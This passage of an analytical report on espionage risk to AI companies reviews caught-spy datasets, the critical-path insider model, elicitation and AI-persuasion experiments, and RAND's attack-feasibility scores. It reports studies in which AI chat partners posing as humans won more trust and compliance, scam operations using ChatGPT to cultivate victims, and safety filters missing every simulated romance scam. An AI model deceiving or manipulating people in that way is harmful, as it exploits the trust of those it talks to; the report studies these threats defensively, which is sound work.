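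None of these figures shows the share recruited *after* hiring, which an employer would most like to know. Herbig's recruits include people whom a service approached first and then sent to look for a job with access, as East German intelligence did with Gabriele Gast and Cuban intelligence did with Kendall Myers, who joined the State Department. Carnegie Mellon University's training slides, *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020), separate spies into volunteers, those "recruited in place" and those "dispatched". Herbig counts the last two together as recruits. The British figure of 6 per cent suggests that infiltrators are uncommon, but it covers a mixture of offences, and few of the people involved were working for a foreign service.

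The Chinese list may also undercount insiders, because an employee can help hackers get in. CSIS calls hacking China's preferred method, and 46 per cent of the incidents involved it. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* treats "insider-facilitated" network intrusion as a category of its own and reports cases in several infrastructure sectors. If investigators see only the intrusion, a public list records the incident as hacking and omits the employee.

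### Friends, relatives and lovers

Of the 87 spies in Herbig's dataset who were recruited, a foreign intelligence service recruited 57, a friend recruited 22 and a relative recruited eight. Friends and relatives therefore recruited about a third of this group, and one in seven of all the spies in the dataset. Their share of recruitments rose from 21 per cent before 1980 to 41 per cent since 1990, though the later figure is based on only eleven people.

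Herbig has no code for lovers, so the table of recruiters cannot show how many Americans fell into a honey trap. The codes also overlap. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, was recruited through Marta Velazquez, a friend from graduate school who was already a Cuban agent. A coder has to choose between "friend" and "foreign intelligence service" for such a case, though both partly fit. Daniel, the invented adviser who befriended Lena, would be coded as an intelligence service, although the whole recruitment depended on friendship. The data show only that between 30 and 87 of these spies, or 14 to 42 per cent, were recruited through a personal relationship.

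CSIS says that China's traditional recruitment of agents usually relies on "sex or money", but gives no figures for either. Some of its entries involve romances, such as the one between Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, and a Chinese graduate student. Most entries are too brief to show how the people involved met.

Personal relationships can also give spies access to secrets, which a count of recruiters does not measure. Sixty-two of Herbig's offenders had no security clearance when they began, and 21 of them relied on an accomplice who had access, often a husband, wife or friend. An intelligence service that cannot get near an engineer might therefore try to recruit someone the engineer already trusts.

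The label "volunteer" describes only how the spying started, so personal ties may still have mattered later. Robert Hanssen of the FBI approached the Soviets on his own initiative, but Herbig compares his letters to his Russian handlers to those of a lover who fears rejection. As with Höke and Vassall, a person may have continued spying for a different reason than they started.

### Motives, and what changed after the Cold War

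Herbig's coders recorded a main motive for each person and, where the evidence suggested it, a second and a third. The percentages below, calculated from Herbig's counts, are the shares of people who had each motive, whether as their main, second or third.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
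| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

These numbers differ from the ones people usually quote. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the latest group, or more than half. Herbig's summary puts the figure at 28 per cent of the group, but that is money's share of all the motives recorded.

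*Divided loyalties* means a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. *Ingratiation* is the wish to win favour with a family member, friend or handler. Of the motives in the dataset, it is the closest to the one recruiters exploit when they cultivate someone. People in this category usually said they had been helping someone. One helped a lover with her graduate research, and another helped a father in prison. Since 1990, ingratiation has played some part in a third of the cases.

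The increase is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Coders recorded about one and a half motives per person in the earliest group and two in the latest, perhaps because recent cases have had more press coverage. When coders record more motives per person, any motive that is usually secondary will appear more often. The share of people whose *main* motive was ingratiation rose only from 7 to 10 per cent. Ingratiation therefore seems to contribute often to a person's decision to spy, but it is fairly rarely enough on its own.

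Coercion has nearly vanished as a motive, and this decline doesn't depend on how many motives the coders recorded. Five people in the earliest group spied mainly because they were coerced, and nobody in the later groups did. Herbig gives two reasons. Communist governments in Eastern Europe can no longer threaten the relatives of people living in the West, and a threat to reveal that someone is gay has lost much of its force in the United States. The KGB would find it harder to blackmail someone like Vassall now. Threats against family in other countries remain possible, and CSIS thinks that Chinese nationals with close relatives in China are more vulnerable to them.

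These findings are uncertain because the coders inferred motives from published accounts and interviewed nobody. For some people, the only evidence was what they said after they were caught. They had a reason to say they wanted to help, since a judge might be more sympathetic to that than to wanting money.

### Foreign ties and length of service

Foreign ties have become much more common among caught spies. In the latest group, 58 per cent had foreign business or professional contacts, against 18 per cent before 1980 and 19 per cent in the 1980s. Naturalised citizens make up a third of the latest group, up from about a fifth of the earliest. Their larger share explains only part of the change, because such contacts also became more common among spies born in the United States, rising from six of 53 in the earliest group to 19 of 44 in the latest.

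Herbig's table combines "no" and "unknown", so some of the early spies may have had international contacts that no newspaper mentioned. More importantly, nobody has compared the figures with those for colleagues who didn't spy. International contacts have become more common in technical and professional work generally, and the rise among spies may be no steeper than the rise among everyone else.

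The same gap weakens CSIS's claim that nationality predicts espionage but ethnicity does not. Private Chinese citizens account for 41 per cent of the incidents in which CSIS could identify the actor and intent. But the list contains only espionage by China, so Chinese citizens were bound to feature heavily, and CSIS doesn't compare them with the far larger number who work in the United States and steal nothing. The share also varies between editions, as CSIS's earlier *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), which had 152 incidents, put it at 30 per cent.

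These figures also don't show how long people work somewhere before they first offend. Age is a poor substitute for length of employment, but it suggests that the typical offender is not a new recruit who joined with a plan. Half of Herbig's latest group were 40 or older when they began, and only 16 per cent were in their twenties. The British study also suggests this, since its typical insider, as NPSA quotes it, "saw an opportunity to exploit their access once they were employed". Neither finding shows whether people first offended in their first year or their fifteenth.

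### The critical path

Counting motives doesn't explain why one resentful employee spies and a thousand others grumble and go home. The best-known attempt at an explanation is the "critical path" model, which the psychologist Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015. According to Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, risk builds up as four kinds of factor accumulate, in roughly this order:

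1. **Personal predispositions**, which the person brings to the job. These include serious mental health or alcohol problems, difficulty getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile or competing interests.
2. **Stressors**, such as debt, a bereavement or a bad performance review.
3. **Concerning behaviour** that colleagues can see, such as rows, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
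4. **A poor response by the organisation**, which may ignore the behaviour, or may handle it so harshly that it gives the person a new grievance.

Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show all four and that a good manager can take someone off the path. They draw on case histories and earlier studies. In a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Research from the same year found that 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed anything over. In a study of attacks on computer systems, 80 per cent of the offenders had already come to their employer's attention for concerning behaviour. In 31 per cent of insider attacks in the financial sector, someone else, most often a colleague, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities.

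That last finding is the most useful, because it describes something an employer could have acted on. The others are harder to interpret. Almost everyone who stays in a job long enough has a bad experience there, so 92 per cent means little without the figure for people who never spied. The increase from 78 to 92 per cent could simply reflect the time that passed between the first contact and the first delivery. Some of the drinking may have been a result of spying, since nine of the 24 said they drank more while spying. Hindsight can also distort the findings, because a researcher who already knows that someone was a spy can read significance into a minor argument at work.

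Other data fit the model less well. Carnegie Mellon University found signs of disgruntlement in only 4.6 per cent of the insiders it studied, whereas Herbig's coders found disgruntlement in 30 per cent of recent spies. Part of the gap arises because the two groups committed different offences, and part presumably because the researchers counted different things as signs of disgruntlement.

The model also suits volunteers better than recruits. It describes a troubled person whose troubles visibly worsen, and much of the evidence for the later steps comes from sabotage and hacking. "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," Shaw and Sellers write. Burkett would disagree, since he argues that the principles of influence bring in people without an obvious weakness. Lena had one stressor, a manager who took credit for her work, and perhaps nothing else on the list. Someone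 in her position may show fewer signs over time, because she now complains to a sympathetic friend instead of at the office.

Shaw has since revised the model to partly account for such people. *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* adds immaturity to the predispositions and divides it into gullibility and naivety, with Clayton Lonetree as the example of naivety. Shaw calls the model a "useful heuristic" and says it was never meant to be definitive, which seems right. It's a sensible list of things for a manager to ask about, but there is not yet good evidence that it can distinguish a future spy from other unhappy employees.

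### Who gets caught

Every figure so far describes spies who were caught. If some kinds of spy are easier to catch than others, the mix in these datasets will differ from the mix among all spies.

Suppose 100 insiders steal company secrets. Forty are clumsy volunteers who call an embassy or offer files for sale online, and skilled handlers recruited the other 60. Investigators catch 20 of the volunteers but only six of the recruits. A researcher who studies those 26 cases will report that 23 per cent were recruits, when the true share was 60 per cent.

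Applying the same calculation in reverse to Herbig's figures, which include 120 volunteers, gives an estimate of the true share of American spies who were recruited. If investigators were equally good at catching recruits and volunteers, that share is 42 per cent, the same as in the figures. If they caught volunteers three times as readily, it is 69 per cent. If they caught recruits twice as readily, it is 27 per cent.

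Datasets of caught spies probably overstate the share who volunteered, because volunteers are easier to catch. The most common way for an American to volunteer has been to contact a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the entrances of the likely ones and tries to tap their telephones. Its agents also pose as foreign buyers. In the 1980s, when the share of volunteers was at its highest, the authorities stopped 39 per cent of offenders before they had passed on anything. A recruited spy has a professional handler, whose job is partly to prevent such mistakes.

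But other people know about recruits and can give them away, a risk that lone volunteers avoid. Montes told the FBI about Velazquez after her own arrest, and a defector probably exposed Vassall. An engineer who copies files and sells them only once has no handler who might defect. On balance, the records seem more likely to understate skilled recruitment than to overstate it, but nobody knows by how much, and the multiplier of three above is only an illustration.

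The database's end date also distorts the record. Herbig reports that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the earliest group to 18 per cent in the latest, and calls this heartening for counterespionage. Some of the fall must be an artefact, because the database ends in 2015 and so omits anyone who began in 2008 and was still undiscovered seven years later. Velazquez began in 1983, and the public didn't learn of her until 2013. The most careful spies of the latest group are the most likely to be missing, and if they are mostly recruits, the group's 41 per cent share of recruits is also too low.

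The number of investigations gives some idea of how much never becomes public. In 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours (quoted in House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). CSIS's public list has 224 incidents from more than two decades. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, since many investigations will come to nothing, but the public list is a small and uneven sample.

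### From government secrets to AI companies

Even a complete and accurate record of American spies would only partly apply to AI companies. The 209 people in Herbig's database are all American citizens, while AI companies hire researchers from all over the world. The database excludes foreign nationals even when they took part in the same plot. The secrets were also different. Herbig discusses economic espionage at length but places only one of the 209 in that category. Nearly all the others passed on, or tried to pass on, government or military information.

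The Chinese list is closer in subject, since 54 per cent of its incidents involved attempts to get commercial technology. Many of those entries describe an engineer who took files from an American employer to a Chinese competitor or a start-up, but they seldom record whose idea it was. In industry, a job offer can serve much the same purpose as a handler, since it can provide flattery, money and a reason to bring something along. It can also be entirely legal, so a rival who wants know-how may not need a spy. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, regards insiders as the most damaging route in Chinese economic espionage. That is compatible with CSIS's finding that hacking is the most frequent route, because a rival may gain more from one good engineer than from hacking many email accounts.

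Some of these findings should apply to AI companies better than others. People who acted without being approached make up a large share of every dataset that counts them separately, across different countries and offences, so an AI company that worried only about seducers and false friends would be ignoring much of the problem. Friends, relatives and the wish to please will probably play some part too, since none of these is unique to government. The exact shares are less likely to carry over. Money might matter less to very well-paid researchers, or more when the sums on offer are larger. Divided loyalty may mean something different to an employee who owes a company no allegiance beyond a contract.

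Of the Americans known to have spied, 42 per cent were recruited. For the same reason, this is not the probability that anyone will try to recruit Lena. Estimating a company's risk from it would require knowing how many of the company's employees spy, which cannot be learned from a dataset that contains only spies.

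## Experiments on building trust and drawing out information

Datasets of caught spies leave out people who refused, so they can't show how often recruitment succeeds. Experiments can measure success rates because experimenters know how many people they approached and what each one did. But experiments can use only invented secrets and harmless favours, and how far their results apply to an engineer at an AI company depends a lot on what the experimenters asked people to do.

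### Giving away more than one thinks

Psychologists have studied elicitation largely through the Scharff technique, named after Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War who preferred friendly conversation to threats. The technique works by leading the source to believe that the interviewer already knows most of the story. The source then sees little point in guarding the details, and can't easily tell which of them are new to the interviewer.

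*Eliciting intelligence from sources* (Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz, 2015) describes its experiment as the first scientific test of the Scharff technique, and later studies mostly keep a similar design. A participant plays a source who knows part of a plan for a terrorist attack. The participant is told to reveal neither too much nor too little, to imitate a person with some reason to help and some reason to hold back. An interviewer then uses either the Scharff technique or plain questions. Because the researchers wrote the plan, they can count the details that were new to the interviewer and compare the total with the source's own estimate.

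Sources usually gave the Scharff interviewers more new information. They also found it harder to work out what the interviewer wanted, and they consistently underestimated how much they had revealed, according to Simon Oleszkiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence*. The technique has not always beaten plain questions. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman gave a plot to 180 participants in groups of three and interviewed each person alone, and the two methods were equal on one measure.

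For an employer, people's tendency to underestimate how much they revealed may matter more than the extra information itself. If Lena told her company's security team everything she thought she had revealed to Daniel over dinner, her account would probably be honest but incomplete. A company that debriefs its staff after conferences has the same problem, however much it trusts them.

Some of these experiments used experienced interviewers, such as the 64 Norwegian police officers in *Eliciting information from human sources* (Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman, 2017), who were used to dealing with informants. The sources are less realistic. They are easier to draw out than a real insider because they lose nothing by revealing an invented plot and are instructed to reveal some of it. But they also know they are being interviewed, which makes them harder to draw out than an engineer chatting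 beside a conference poster, so I would not expect the exact numbers to carry over. Granhag and Oleszkiewicz co-wrote most of this work, so it would help if other researchers repeated it.

Most of the studies also use only one interview per source, whereas a real source usually meets the same person many times. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman tried to fill this gap in *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing*, with 66 students who expected a series of interviews. Of the Scharff experiments, this one comes closest to a continuing relationship, but it is still far from a friendship.

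### A week with an AI friend

Research on fraud comes closer to Daniel's case. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a romantic or friendly relationship by text message over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Until the scammer brings up money, the cultivation is much like that in Daniel's case.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the volunteers believed both were people. Both partners followed similar plans, which the researchers adapted from scammers'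 playbooks, and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. Their combined questionnaire scores showed more trust in the AI than in the person (p = 0.007, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce). Most of the difference came from emotional trust and a sense of connection. The AI's lead on reliability was small enough to be chance. When the request came, 46 per cent complied with the AI and 18 per cent with the person. The volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, and one called talking to it "almost addictive". A few suspected at some point that one partner was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. Once the researchers revealed that this was the case, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which partner it was.

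The compliance figures rest on very few people: about ten complied with the AI and four with the human partners. If three of the ten had refused, the gap would have halved. The partners also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human partners suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have liked one app better. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training. A career intelligence officer would presumably have done better, and a scammer with months of practice might have too. The study supports the conclusion that an AI can build trust over a week at least as well as a briefly trained amateur, and it used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

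The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the study could not measure how many real targets would ignore the first message.

### One open argument against eight weeks of hints

Two experiments from 2026 used far larger samples, though they tested persuasion rather than friendship. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI, and rated it again.

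The AI systems beat every group of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the topics, prepared for them and stood to win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then tested the effect on donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, compared with about 21p for talking with an AI.

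Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and the accuracy of those claims made little difference. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against it.

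The tie is the more relevant result for someone posing as a friend. A person who answers in under a second with 300 words of facts won't pass for a busy investment adviser, so a service that wanted to keep up the disguise would have to give up most of the AI's lead. It would still have an AI about as persuasive as a champion debater, and could run it in many conversations at once.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. A handler needs cooperation that lasts for years, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain its influence.

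Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slower method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

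I don't think this result shows that patient cultivation is a waste of time, because cultivation is rarely an attempt to change someone's opinions by stealth. Daniel spends months becoming Lena's friend so that he can eventually ask her for something, and he asks fairly openly. The result does count against the idea that a service could wear down an engineer's loyalty through months of slanted remarks from a chatbot. The third group's experience is closer to a recruitment, since ordinary contact came first and a direct attempt followed. But no group had the direct attempt without the earlier contact, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity made people easier to persuade.

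### Cultivating many people at once

Criminals already use AI for part of this work. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers forced to take part. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent made contact and built trust, and senior specialists then took over to extract money. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies.

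None of them described an operation that had handed all of its trust-building to AI. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Intelligence services pay far more for their officers' time, so they may have more reason to automate than the scammers do. SCSP's proposed division of labour between AI and officers resembles the one scam compounds already use between junior and senior staff.

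The companies that supply the models may not notice these scams. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through safety filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google, which correctly identified none of them. The filters look for abuse, threats and openly criminal requests, but the early part of such a scam contains only kindness. People have similar trouble in person. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, a paper on security training, points out that ordinary professional networking uses many of the same techniques as malicious elicitation.

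Getting a reply is harder to automate. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, by the communication researcher Felix Simon (2026), argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a useful but modest saving of between a quarter and a half. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when one American campaign had chatbots text voters, 1.7 per cent replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

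At those rates, messages to 1,000 engineers would bring 17 replies and two or three long conversations. Engineers might be much more likely to answer a flattering invitation than voters were to answer a political text, as the response to Dickson Yeo's job advertisement suggests. But even the voters' rate could be enough for an intelligence service, which may need only one person with the right access, while a campaign needs to change thousands of minds. However, if a thousand strangers wrote to the staff of one company, somebody would probably mention it to a colleague, and a single report could expose the other approaches.

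*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, counts relationship-building as a form of persuasion and argues that AI is probably not yet more persuasive than professionals outside the laboratory. I think that is the safer assumption about an AI working alone, but it is less reassuring when the AI keeps up the friendly messages while an experienced officer decides what to ask for and when.

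### From a small favour to a crime

Changing someone's opinion doesn't guarantee that they will do a small favour, let alone commit a serious crime. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind the debater experiments, measured effects on both opinions and actions. The two effects could be uncorrelated, so a conversation that changes someone's mind may not change their behaviour.

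The favours in these experiments were also tiny. Installing an app takes a minute, and the donors gave away part of a pound they had just received. The share who did as the AI asked, 46 per cent, is therefore not even a rough estimate of the chance that Lena would steal for Daniel.

No ethical experiment could measure that chance directly, because it would have to tempt people into a real theft. Researchers abandoned a much milder experiment, in which covert AI agents argued with unsuspecting Reddit users, after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the agents' tactics.

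Burkett's principle of commitment and consistency might explain how a favour could lead to a crime. But none of these experiments included a second, more serious request, so they don't show how many of the people who installed the app would have gone further, or how far.

The results should carry over best when the target never has to face that choice. An engineer who explains a failed training method to a sympathetic friend, or writes a paid report for a consultancy, may see the request as no bigger than trying an app. The experiments are therefore more relevant to algorithmic secrets than to weights, because few engineers could copy a weights file for a friend and think of it as a small favour.

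## Expert estimates of the threat to AI companies

Experiments have tested only small favours, and AI companies have published little about attempts to recruit their staff, so researchers have asked specialists how likely such an attempt is to succeed. The most careful of these studies are the two RAND reports that supplied the scales for attackers and defences, the first on weights and the second on algorithmic secrets. Both contain high ratings for attacks that work through people. How worrying those ratings are depends a good deal on who gave them and what RAND asked.

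### Estimates for stealing weights

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations. Only two specialised in insider threats.

RAND used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 ways to attack a company's weights, which it sorted into nine categories. Five are mainly technical: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, bypassing that system, and exploiting weaknesses specific to AI. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence.

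The 2024 list has five entries under human intelligence, none of them specifically for romance. The first is "bribes and cooperation", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later described as including favours and help from disgruntled employees, so Daniel's approach to Lena belongs there. The second is extortion. In one version, the attacker persuades someone to take a small step that seems harmless, then tells them it was a serious offence and threatens to report them. The third is planting a trained candidate in a job. The fourth is leverage over the organisation, for instance through an investment that looked innocent when the company accepted it. The fifth is access that the organisation has approved.

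RAND then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are RAND's scores for human intelligence, with three other attacks for comparison:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
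| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access the organisation has approved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff, as in phishing) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Distillation (copying a model through its answers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

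On these figures, an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service (OC4) has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding through bribery or cooperation. Well-organised criminals get the same score. State backing makes more difference to planting a candidate, which takes years. Criminals score 1 for this and the intelligence service scores 3.

RAND scored operations, which can target more than one person, so a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success does not mean that most engineers would betray their employer. Suppose an intelligence service approaches 20 employees, each with a one-in-twenty chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 64 per cent, which would score 4 even though, on average, 19 of the 20 would refuse. The chance would be lower if somebody reported an approach and the company warned the rest.

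RAND also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, even if other attacks were needed to complete the theft. If Lena gave Daniel a login that brought his colleagues one step closer to the right servers, that would count even if they never reached the file. RAND scored the attacks against a hypothetical average technology company with only widely available defences, roughly SL1. A frontier company with better defences should be harder to steal from, though RAND's scores don't show how much harder.

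### How far the specialists agreed

To produce the scores, RAND first asked the experts for estimates, then showed them provisional scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A provisional score could therefore go unchallenged because the experts agreed with it, or because few of them knew enough to object. RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

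The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about human intelligence, and they disagreed more about state attackers than about criminals and amateurs. The 4 for bribery by a foreign service is therefore one of the less certain numbers in the table, and it matters most to a company worried about recruitment. Some experts may have thought such an operation would nearly always work, and others that it would usually fail. They agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort.

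RAND gives a reason to think that the scores are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is plausible and fits the small share of East German spies whom West Germany caught, but outsiders can't check it. The experts' occupations may also bias their scores upward, because people who defend systems for a living see attacks constantly and have professional reasons to take them seriously. Irregular, an AI security company, promotes the 2024 report on its page *Securing AI Model Weights*, which names the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author. Irregular stands to gain when AI companies worry about security, though RAND disclosed Lahav's outside affiliation and the interest doesn't invalidate the scores.

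### Estimates for algorithmic secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted a smaller group of 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. Four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in attacks using human intelligence and three in hardware security. One had expertise in AI research, the occupation that a recruiter seeking algorithmic secrets would target.

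Before the workshop, participants used worksheets to rate how feasible each attack was and how well defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, then compared the attack and defence ratings to find where a proposed security level was too weak or unnecessarily strong. Afterwards, they asked participants to check the draft.

The resulting list has 44 attacks. Six are specific to algorithmic secrets, and two of those, elicitation and the risk from former employees, are forms of human intelligence. Three others involve watching or listening, such as looking over an engineer's shoulder on a train. These methods suit algorithmic secrets because a camera can record a diagram on a whiteboard, though it can't copy two terabytes of weights.

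According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs (OC1). These ratings seem to contradict the 2024 scores, in which amateurs had almost no chance of bribing or blackmailing anyone, but they don't show that amateurs became good at recruiting spies in two years.

Part of the explanation is that the two groups considered different secrets. An amateur is unlikely to persuade an engineer to copy a weights file, but could easily hear something useful at a conference party. The attacks that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say even amateurs can manage involve exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software components. Their main example of the human threat is an employee who accidentally reveals something in a casual conversation or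 a presentation. Seduction, which they describe as a long-term relationship, is hard to fit into the few days an OC1 operation lasts.

The ratings may also measure something different from the 2024 scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that participants judged feasibility on a binary scale, and that they combined those answers into scores from 1 to 5. If 16 of 20 people answer yes, the attack gets a high score, but that score reflects how many people thought the attack could work, not how often it would. Elsewhere they describe the experts as rating each attack from 1 to 5, so the exact procedure is unclear. The 2024 scores stood for ranges of probabilities, so the two sets should not be treated as if they were on the same scale.

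Participants overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence were among the main risks to algorithmic secrets. They disagreed mostly about what to do. Some people with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence thought them essential for defending against states. Measures that would slow research or change a company's culture were also controversial. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about how much a given secret was worth.

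This time seduction has its own entry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reason that frontier AI researchers form a small community that meets often at conferences and social events, where someone could look for a target. They cite only one source for the claim that foreign services use seduction at all, Phillip Knightley's 2010 article on the history of the honey trap in *Foreign Policy*. They give no example of seduction at an AI company, and their examples of bribery and cooperation also come from government service: Ana Montes, Robert Hanssen and two Navy sailors arrested in 2023. The specialists are mostly reasoning from the same kind of history as everyone else, although some of them may know of secret cases.

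### Testimony to Congress

Former officials made broader claims at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on new threats on 21 July 2026, part of the committee's year-long review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind because the campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the targets now included many private companies and that AI would change how governments detect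 human spying.

The fourth witness, Seth Jones of CSIS, said that many American states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. His written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, cites the 2026 conviction of John Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, as the latest example of Chinese intelligence work. Rogers worked for a central bank, so the case shows that China still recruits people, but not that it recruits AI engineers.

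In Defense One's account, none of the four described a particular recruitment at an AI company. David Feith of the Hudson Institute think tank came closer in later testimony to the same committee. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he names hacking, compromised insiders and large-scale distillation as the three main threats to frontier companies. His example of an insider is Leon Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets while he was secretly building a business in China. Feith doesn't suggest that anyone seduced or befriended Ding.

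The testimony is good evidence that experienced people expect foreign intelligence services to target AI companies, but weak evidence of how often those services try or which methods they use. Few cases are known, which may be because they are rare or, if McMaster is right that counterintelligence has lagged, because little effort went into finding them.

### The "sex warfare" reports

The most widely repeated claims about seduction in the technology industry come from an October 2025 article in The Times of London. It said that China and Russia were waging "sex warfare" in Silicon Valley, in which women seduced, and sometimes married, technology workers to obtain secrets.

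The best-known named source was James Mulvenon, the chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, which advises American companies on risks connected with China. He said he was receiving large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from the same type of attractive young Chinese woman. He also said two Chinese women had tried to enter a conference in Virginia about the risks of Chinese investment. The women had information about the event, but the organisers turned them away.

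An unnamed former counterintelligence official told The Times about a Russian woman who worked at an American aerospace company and married a colleague. He said she had attended a modelling academy and a Russian "soft-power" school, and later reappeared in the United States as a cryptocurrency expert. He considered such lifelong operations common.

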